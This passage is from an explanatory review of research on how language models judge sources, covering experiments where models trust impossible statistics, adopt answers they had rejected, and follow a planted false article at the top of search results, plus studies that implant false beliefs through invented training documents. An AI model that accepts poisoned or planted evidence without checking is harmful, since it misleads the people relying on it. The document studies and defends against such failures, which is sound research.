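Jargon alone had much less effect. An analyst who had "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" influenced the estimates hardly more than one who gave no method. The cue therefore has to be plausible. OLMo was a partial exception, choosing the jargon-using analyst as most credible 78% of the time, up from 9% for the bare figure.

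The speaker's standing had little effect on the index. Adding signs of seniority to the partner's message had no measurable average effect, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by 0.018. By comparison, giving a lone analyst a method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445.

Much of that increase is reasonable, since data from 2,400 accounts should count for more than a partner's gut feeling. The mistake is giving extra credit for statistics that can't be right, even if the analyst miscalculated the interval by accident.

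### What they could spot when asked

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked it to review the statistics. The results depended heavily on the scenario.

In the investment scenario, the models named the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 where the valid version had 0.71. Five models identified this as too high in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%.

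The marketing flaw was much harder to spot, and the models caught it in 0% to 23% of reviews. The analyst had compared 14 regions, some with the advertising and some without. One way to calculate a p-value here is to consider every way of splitting the regions into two groups of seven and count how many would give a result at least as extreme. There are 3,432 splits, and the real one always counts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported a smaller value, 0.00003.

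The table compares what Opus 4.5 did when reviewing the claim and when reading the thread.

| | Named the flaw in a review | Questioned it in the thread | Chose the analyst as most credible, valid → impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100% | 15.4% | 98% → 52% |
| Marketing | 15% | 1.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Disease | 96% | 1.7% | 98% → 100% |

Lack of knowledge is enough to explain the marketing result. The result may not be a mistake, because the analyst didn't say how the p-value was calculated, and the limit applies to only one method of calculating it.

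The disease result fits the idea that models can check but don't. Opus nearly always objected to the correlation in a review, but it almost never did so in the thread, and it trusted the analyst as much as before. This flaw is less clear-cut than the impossible interval. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such correlations at about 0.75 but also cite published values of about 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible rather than strictly impossible.

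The investment result is more favourable to the models than the 74% average suggests. Pradhan and Goley also calculated what share of all four sources' influence belonged to the analyst, including in threads where other sources agreed with the analyst. In the investment scenario, the shares for three of the models were:

| | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
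| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |

These models gave the impossible interval almost no extra credit. The other three gave it some, but less than they gave the valid one. In the marketing and disease scenarios, all six models gave impossible statistics at least as much influence as valid ones. The 74% average therefore covers one flaw that the models partly discounted and two that they didn't discount.

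The models' written reasoning also shows that they only partly discount claims they question. In the investment thread, Opus still endorsed the analyst in 65% of the cases where it questioned the interval, and Sonnet did so in 48%. These rates are approximate because another model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human about which passages questioned the statistics.

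The reviews may also make the models look more capable than they are. Under the reviewing prompt, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so they would often have objected to a wrong number whether or not they could tell it was wrong. Opus did show real ability on the investment interval, where it worked out how wide the interval should have been.

### What a checklist changed

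If models can check sources but don't, telling them to check should help. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. The first, an instruction to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. The second was an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. The researchers meant the checklist as a best case, since a real user wouldn't know the flaw in advance.

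The table gives the index for a lone analyst, before and after adding the checklist.

| | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

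Opus and Sonnet became much less trusting of impossible statistics, but also less trusting of valid ones. GPT-5.4 lost only a little trust in the valid ones. One likely reason is that only the analyst reported any method or statistics. A partner's gut feeling includes no interval to check, so an instruction to scrutinise statistics applies almost entirely to the analyst. The reviews suggest another reason, which is that these models find something to criticise in valid statistics whenever someone asks them to look.

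The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The models did use some of their ability to check once the prompt named the flaw, so Pradhan and Goley are too harsh when they conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". But Qwen and OLMo also came to trust the impossible statistics more, perhaps because the checklist drew attention to the only source with numbers to check.

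Letting the models reason before answering didn't solve the problem either. Pradhan and Goley tested four of them with reasoning on and off, and valid and impossible statistics had similar effects in both settings. In Qwen, reasoning roughly doubled the added influence of a method with valid statistics, from 0.11 to 0.24.

### Looking inside the models

Pradhan and Goley used probes to find out what Qwen and OLMo register as they read. A probe detects a pattern in a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer. The researchers averaged the activations separately for threads with a suitable method and threads with unsuitable jargon, and used the difference between the two averages as a scale for placing new threads. They trained the probe on one scenario and tested it on another so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the words of a single message.

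The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random thread of one kind above a random thread of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo when separating suitable from unsuitable methods, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when separating valid from impossible statistics. The models' activations therefore contained a general pattern for whether a method was suitable, but the probes found almost none for whether the statistics were possible.

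Length and vocabulary don't seem to explain the first result. The unsuitable descriptions were shorter, but the OLMo probe still scored 0.79 after the researchers removed the effect of length. The descriptions in different scenarios also shared few words. But each scenario had only one suitable and one unsuitable method, so very few examples support "kind of method" as the explanation.

When the models received only the analyst's claim, the probes for impossible statistics appeared to work, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the thread suppresses a signal the models otherwise have, but this is doubtful. The averages count a probe that gets everything backwards as a success, which happened when probes were transferred between the disease scenario and the others. A probe trained on the investment claims also separated the marketing claims perfectly in OLMo,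 although OLMo never named the marketing flaw when asked to review the claim. The probe was probably detecting something simpler, such as the very small p-values in the impossible versions of both.

A probe also can't show that a model uses what the probe detects. To test this, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, mainly on Qwen. They added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, which disrupted the estimate. They then restored the original activations at one layer and one group of words at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate returned.

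Restoring the description mattered most in the earlier layers. In the later layers, the position just before the model's answer mattered most. The description therefore influenced the estimate. The results for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, and a separate analysis found no part of the network that counteracted the impossible ones. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description's effect fell almost to zero.

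The tracing has two main limits. The researchers made the model answer without reasoning first, so the results may not describe a model that thinks at length. Qwen also followed the analyst least of the models, with an index of 0.24, and the researchers had no access to the inner workings of Claude or GPT-5.4.

### Rejecting an answer, then using it

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that models can check what they are told but don't. They measured three abilities separately: producing an answer, judging someone else's answer, and deciding whether to use that answer. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open models, with problems ranging from arithmetic to genetics.

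In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127. Checking the last digit wouldn't catch this error, because both numbers end in 7, though it would catch 138. A model given the calculator's answer must either use it, reject it or redo the calculation.

The models could often recognise wrong solutions to logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy several conditions. But when a user or a tool supplied those wrong solutions and the prompt asked for an answer to the puzzle, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had correctly rejected. Missing knowledge can't explain these mistakes, because the puzzles need no outside facts and the models had already shown that they could check the solutions. Adopting a supplied solution is easier than finding one, and nothing in the task required the models to check it first.

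Kawada and Kellis describe the process with a formula. In simplified form, it is

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + push from the evidence

where w is how much of its initial view the model keeps. A rational reader would keep all of it (w = 1) and then add the new evidence. In the arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially thinks its own answer is nine times as likely as the one a tool proposes. If w is 0.4, those odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the tool's report adds any push of its own. The models kept more of their initial view when a number came from a user than when the same number came from a tool, so the apparent source mattered too.

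A model's judgement of a proposed answer was also detectable as a pattern in its activations. Changing that pattern barely affected the final answer in Llama but did affect it in Gemma, so the separation between checking an answer and using the result varies between models. Models were also more likely to act on a correct rejection when the check took little work.

Models with search tools sometimes don't read the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and found that they answered without opening a page between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time, depending on the model. Answers based only on the short previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, versus 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page. The models chose when to open pages, so the kind of question may account for part of that difference.

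A source doesn't have to be credible to influence a model. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was right 0% of the time. Any proposed answer may influence a model, and a respectable source may add to that influence. The two models didn't fully use what they were told about the predictor, which resembles the earlier finding that models rate news sites partly correctly but don't fully apply those ratings.

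### Shortcuts in the training text

A learned shortcut could explain why a model would accept a plausible method without checking its numbers. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that usually accompanied the right answer in training, even though the feature doesn't make the answer right. Early fact-checking systems did this when they treated "did not" as a sign that a claim was false.

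Pradhan and Goley suggest that analytical language is a similar case. In published writing, a detailed and suitable method usually accompanies careful work, so learning to recognise one helps a model predict the next word. But published statistics are nearly always possible, whoever reports them. If only one interval in a thousand were impossible, learning to spot it would hardly help with prediction. This account fits their main results, including the finding that unsuitable jargon didn't persuade models, but they didn't examine any training text to test it.

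*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that ordinary training can teach a model which sources to trust. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and gave a small model definitions of those aliases, for example, that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, which acted as sources. Definitions with one tag matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and those with the other tag didn't.

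The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions that could reveal which were right. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers reflected the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. Nothing in the second round of training had rewarded this, so the model had carried over what it learned about the tags.

In another version, each tag was accurate only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the other training data. This resembles the Massey Hall error, because the label of a usually reliable source outweighed evidence about the claim itself.

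The effects were small, and the data were artificial. In one test, definitions with a completely new tag had more influence than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), a later study that used more realistic text, found that naming sources had little effect. The researchers trained models on invented documents that all supported a false fact. Some versions of the documents named real, respected people and institutions, some named believable invented ones, and some named none. The models adopted the false fact about equally strongly with each version. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

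The two experiments are compatible. In the earlier one, the tags predicted which definitions were right, so learning them was useful to the model. In the later one, every document agreed, so distinguishing between sources wasn't necessary. Still, the later result counts against the simple theory that models absorb more from any text that names an authority. It also resembles the thread experiment, where technical detail had an effect but seniority didn't.

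Both experiments concern what a model learns during training. Neither shows that the same learning explains how the model treats a source in a prompt.

### What raters reward

Developers also train models on judgements about which answers are better. If raters prefer confident answers with many sources, a model may learn to make its answers look reliable.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects raters. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Paid raters then marked each text for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

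| Instruction to the model | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the raters found the fewest. The raters were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many apparently didn't, or didn't look hard enough. The researchers warn that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but carelessness alone wouldn't make the two groups' results go in opposite directions.

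Raters also gave higher overall scores to texts that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts received similar scores. Hosking and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that could search the web. Citations that supported a claim made users more likely to prefer an answer, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.29 and 0.27 on the study's scale). Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking the sources.

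Experts were less easily swayed by citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions. A moderately larger number of citations (one standard deviation) lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. When four language models judged the same pairs, variety helped more, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although the models couldn't open any of the sources. Developers who use model judges in place of people might therefore strengthen a preference for answers that look well sourced.

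These studies show that ratings can reward the wrong qualities in a model's writing, but not that ratings change what the model treats as true when it reads. A model could learn to write "according to the World Factbook" because users like it, and still treat a claim as unverified when a user introduces it with the same words.

The closest evidence on reading comes from Pradhan and Goley, who tested OLMo 3 after successive stages of its training. The first stage taught it to imitate example answers. The second, preference training, used pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The last two stages rewarded it for answers that a program could check. The table gives differences in the index for a lone analyst.

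| Stage | Suitable method with valid statistics, minus bare figure | Suitable method minus jargon | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preferences | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Checkable answers, first round | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Checkable answers, second round | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The method already had a large effect before preference training, which then reduced it. This is evidence against ratings being the main cause, at least in this model. Rewarding checkable answers made OLMo better at telling a suitable method from jargon but barely better at recognising impossible statistics. A maths problem with a checkable answer normally starts from correct figures, so a model can earn the reward without checking them.

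The comparison doesn't show that the training text is responsible either, because Pradhan and Goley didn't test OLMo before the imitation stage, when it had learned only from raw text. The habit could have come from that text or from the example answers. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the raw model, then train copies of it on ratings that reward or penalise citations and see whether the copies read sources differently.

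### The Massey Hall model again

The thread experiment doesn't apply directly to the Massey Hall tweet, which contained no method or statistics. Seniority had no measurable effect in the thread, but the word "expert" changed many answers in the multiple-choice tests. Different cues may therefore work in different ways, even if they produce similar results.

Missing knowledge clearly contributed, since the model couldn't look anything up. But it didn't need facts about Prince to recognize that a tweet can't be used to verify its own claim. It even raised the right objection and then dropped it, much as Sonnet identified the impossible interval and followed the analyst anyway.

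One transcript can't show whether the model made a sound judgement but didn't use it, or only repeated a familiar warning. Kawada and Kellis's method could help settle this. A researcher could show the model many such tweets, ask only whether each contains evidence that somebody checked the claim, and compare the answers with the reasons the model gives when it sorts the same tweets into rumours and non-rumours.

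## What makes the error rarer?

A good remedy makes a model better at telling true claims from false ones, not just less likely to accept claims in general. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 true claims and 60 of 100 false ones when each has a confident named source. A stern warning in the prompt might reduce those figures to 50 and 30. The model would accept half as many false claims, but it would also reject 30 more true ones, and the gap would still be 20. A remedy that reduced only the number of false claims accepted, from 60 to 30, would widen the gap to 50.

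Prompts that ask the model to rate sources or give it a checklist help a little. The remedies below make larger changes, either to the model's training or to the evidence it receives.

### Training on one story in several styles

Wu and colleagues, who rewrote fake news in the style of CNN, also built a detector to withstand such rewriting. They called it SheepDog and trained it, starting from RoBERTa, in four steps:

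1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a tone typical of reliable outlets (such as "neutral") and once in a tone typical of unreliable ones (such as "sensational").
2. The detector judges the original and both rewrites.
3. Training penalises the detector for misjudging the original, and also for judging a rewrite differently from the original.
4. For fake articles, GPT-3.5 picks reasons from a list, such as "false or misleading information", and the detector learns to predict those too.

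The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on articles as published and after restyling.

| | RoBERTa, original | SheepDog, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 88.39 | 76.17 | 80.99 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 75.75 | 71.00 | 74.45 |
| Labeled Unreliable News | 82.12 | 93.04 | 52.47 | 85.63 |

The higher score reflects better separation of fake articles from real ones, because half of the articles are fake and a detector that called everything fake would score only 33. The rewrites accounted for most of the improvement. Removing them lowered the score on restyled Labeled Unreliable News articles to 53.27, while removing the list of reasons lowered it only to 84.83.

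GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, which may have made the test easier. Later results are more mixed. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) reports that SheepDog's performance dropped when rewriting changed an article's sentiment. The detector in *MANTIS* (2026), trained on several kinds of rewriting, beat SheepDog on all four restyled versions of PolitiFact. The sentiment study's detector beat the *MANTIS* detector on two of them.

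All of these detectors classify an article from its text. They can learn that stories about miracle cures tend to be fake, but a plausible report of a local event contains little evidence of whether it is true, whatever its style.

### Labelling documents by credibility

A model that can read several documents could instead receive a label saying how far to trust each one. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models often made poor use of such labels, so they trained some to use them:

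1. A search program scores how well each document matches a question, and the scores become "high", "medium" or "low" credibility.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to the labels.
3. The model trains on these explanations.

One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In its hardest version, three of every four articles were made up, and all of those were labeled "low". The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

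| | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Much of the gain may have come from extra training of any kind. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on similar data without labels. With labels in the prompt, that version got 38.3% or 42.7% right (the paper gives both figures), so learning to use labels added at most six points here. It added far more on questions where outdated news could mislead the model. The version trained with labels got 82.6% of those right, compared with 58.9% for the version trained without them.

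The labels in the fake-news test also nearly gave away the answer. In practice, someone has to produce those labels, and a wrong one can mislead a model, as Su and colleagues showed by swapping "HIGH" and "LOW".

Discarding every document with a low label can reduce accuracy. ChatGPT answered 40.8% of the fake-news questions correctly when it was given all the articles with their labels, but only 29.1% when the researchers removed those with low labels. Removal should have eliminated all the invented articles, but it probably eliminated many real ones too, because an article also got a low label if it matched the question poorly. On outdated news, discarding raised ChatGPT's score from 67.3% to 76.9%.

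### How fact-checkers judge a source

Professional fact-checkers usually judge an unfamiliar source by lateral reading. They scan the page briefly, then open new tabs and search for the site and its claims.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site they were judging, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

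Leaving the page is not enough. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students did so but searched poorly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase. The fact-checkers also looked over the search results before clicking on one. The study included only ten fact-checkers and didn't try to teach their method to anyone else, so its results can't separate the benefit of lateral reading from that of professional experience.

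### Background checks for models

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, had language models write media background checks. These are short summaries of who owns and funds a news source, what its political leanings are, and which fact-checks it has failed. One model drafts a check from memory. A program then runs seven searches about the source, a second model extracts answers from the results, and the first model adds them to the draft.

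GPT-3.5's summaries reproduced only 22.7% of the facts in checks written by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and 26.1% with search. The scoring method is imperfect, since it gave the volunteers' own checks only 84.1%. Newer models have hardly improved on this measure. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports 24.8% for GPT-5 mini from memory and 27.8% with retrieved documents, though GPT-5 mini made fewer errors than the older OpenAI models.

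Even thin summaries of a source's background helped readers. Schlichtkrull gave 11 researchers questions, each with two web pages that disagreed. The researchers rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 2.88 out of 5 without a background check and 1.95 with one. Some of those without a check looked up the sources themselves, a practice called lateral reading.

GPT-4 then answered questions using one page at a time, with and without a background check. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26. They still preferred the answer with the check when the page was trustworthy, so the checks did more than make GPT-4 dismissive. But these are preferences, and an answer that mentions a site's owner may sound careful without being more accurate.

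In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The table shows the models' accuracy and macro F1 when they used the volunteers' background checks in different ways.

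| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 71.4%, 0.661 | 77.6%, 0.708 |
| Majority vote among passages | 79.9%, 0.460 | 79.5%, 0.458 |
| Unreliable sources removed | 71.5%, 0.663 | 77.7%, 0.710 |
| Credible sources ranked higher | 67.8%, 0.628 | 75.1%, 0.678 |
| Background added to each passage | 73.2%, 0.680 | 79.9%, 0.731 |

Majority voting looks accurate only because 486 of the 611 claims were false. Answering "no" every time would give 79.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.443, and voting mostly made the model reject everything. Adding the background to each passage improved both measures by about two points. For Llama, background raised F1 by at most about three points when the prompting method stayed the same, compared with the ten-point gain Ge and colleagues describe.

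Removing unreliable sources barely helped. Ge and colleagues suggest that removing them can take away evidence a model needs for comparison. Ranking sources by credibility made results worse, probably because the most credible page doesn't always address the claim.

Some systems use human ratings directly. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) searches the web, looks up each publisher's rating at Media Bias/Fact Check, and stores the rating with the extracted passages before another model gives a verdict. This avoids thin summaries, but a good rating for a newspaper doesn't confirm a particular story in it. The ratings and background checks also come from sources that somebody has to trust, and Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking those sources too would never end.

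### Why searching is not yet checking

A model that searches the web can still mistake the claims on the first page it finds for verified fact. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested six OpenAI models on questions about four invented worlds, each with its own websites. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The article cited made-up studies, statistics or quotations that no other page supported, while several other articles backed the correct answer.

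GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools barely more often, an average of 6.61 times instead of 6.45. Accuracy among people with the same tools fell from 98% to 93%, though the sample was small. The experiment didn't vary the false article's position or style, so it can't show whether the models trusted the article because of its rank or its apparent evidence. All six models tested are more than a year old.

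In those worlds, a reader could have found the right answer by counting articles. On the real web, several pages may repeat one original. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.50, and a certain kind of report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 0.80, and three independent reports raise it to 0.98. If two of the three only copied the other, the probability stays at 0.80.

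Copied documents are a problem for any method that rewards agreement. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a document's credibility from how well it fits with the other documents. This needs no human ratings, but a set of copies would presumably score well. Copies also repeat the original's credibility cues, so ten pages containing the words "police told the BBC" may all trace back to one phone call.

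Even when a claim comes with a link, someone still has to open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may write a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence.

### Matching evidence to each part of a claim

A page may support only part of a claim. A report that "a gunman shot a soldier and police have arrested three people" could be right about the shooting and wrong about the arrests. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested whether splitting such claims helps. That February, they published 399 complex claims from PHEME, divided into 1,169 sub-claims.

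GPT-3.5 split each claim into sub-claims, and people checked the result. Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims "true", "false" or "unverified" and marked the sentences that justified each label, using news articles from within two days of the event. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false, leaving out claims that nobody had settled.

| What the model received | Macro F1 |
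|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

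Splitting claims into sub-claims clearly helped only when the model received both matching evidence and correct labels for the sub-claims. The rise from 0.564 to 0.587 could be due to chance. When Qwen had to label the sub-claims itself, matching the evidence kept its score from collapsing, although the two scores in that comparison come from a smaller test set. On another fact-checking dataset, splitting claims without matching the evidence lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

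Even the best score is surprisingly low for a model that had the correct label for every part. This may be partly because PHEME's labels apply to the story rather than the individual post. The best setup also relied on people to find the right sentences for each sub-claim, which is much of the work of checking.

### When to answer "unverified"

Some parts of a claim will have no good evidence either way. *The SMeL Test* (2025) includes such cases by giving a model a single untrustworthy source that answers a question. The model should decline to answer instead of copying the source.

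The more harm a mistake would do, the more readily a model should decline to give a verdict. If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and "unverified" does neither, a model should give a verdict only when it is more than 75% sure. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the models remained highly confident even as their accuracy collapsed.

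Saying "unverified" more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining verdicts more accurate. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen, which labeled 15.8% of sub-claims "unverified", with a smaller network that labeled 35.0% that way. When the evidence did settle a sub-claim, the network gave a verdict 66.7% of the time and Qwen 85.7%, but their verdicts were right about equally often (62.5% for the network and 64.6% for Qwen). The network caught 3.9% of the false sub-claims and Qwen caught 31.4%, although the test contained only about 21 false sub-claims.

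Akhter and colleagues conclude that a cautious "unverified" label harms the final verdict less than a confident wrong one. That is plausible, but when each sub-claim had its own evidence, the final score was no better with the cautious network's labels (0.584) than with Qwen's (0.596).

When most well-sourced reports are true, an overly cautious model can reject more true reports than false ones. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 such reports and 950 are true. A model that rejects 80% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones will reject 40 false reports and 95 true ones. If it instead marks these 135 reports "unverified" and passes them to a person, the true ones are only delayed, which is much better than losing them unless a report is urgent, such as a flood warning.

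### Checking one claim

Take an invented post: "Northgate pool will close for good on Friday after engineers found cracks in the roof, the council tells Harbour Radio."

1. **List the separate claims.** The pool will close on Friday, it won't reopen, and engineers found cracks. Whether the council spoke to Harbour Radio is a fourth claim, and confirming it wouldn't settle the other three.
2. **Decide what would settle each one.** The council runs the pool, so its own notice could settle the closing date. The cracks need an engineer's report.
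3. **Leave the post.** Search for the pool, the council and the radio station by name, and look over the results before opening any.
4. **Trace each report to its origin.** Suppose the search finds five articles. Four repeat Harbour Radio's sentence word for word, so together with the broadcast they count as one source. The fifth links to the council's notice.
5. **Match the evidence to each claim.** Give each one its own verdict.

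| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pool will close on Friday | The council's notice gives Friday as the closing date | Supported |
| Engineers found cracks | The notice mentions a roof inspection but no findings | Unverified |
| The pool won't reopen | The notice gives no reopening date | Unverified |

A useful answer would tell swimmers that the pool closes on Friday for a roof inspection, and that only Harbour Radio has reported cracks or a permanent closure. Marking the whole post "unverified" would hide the closing date, which the council has confirmed.
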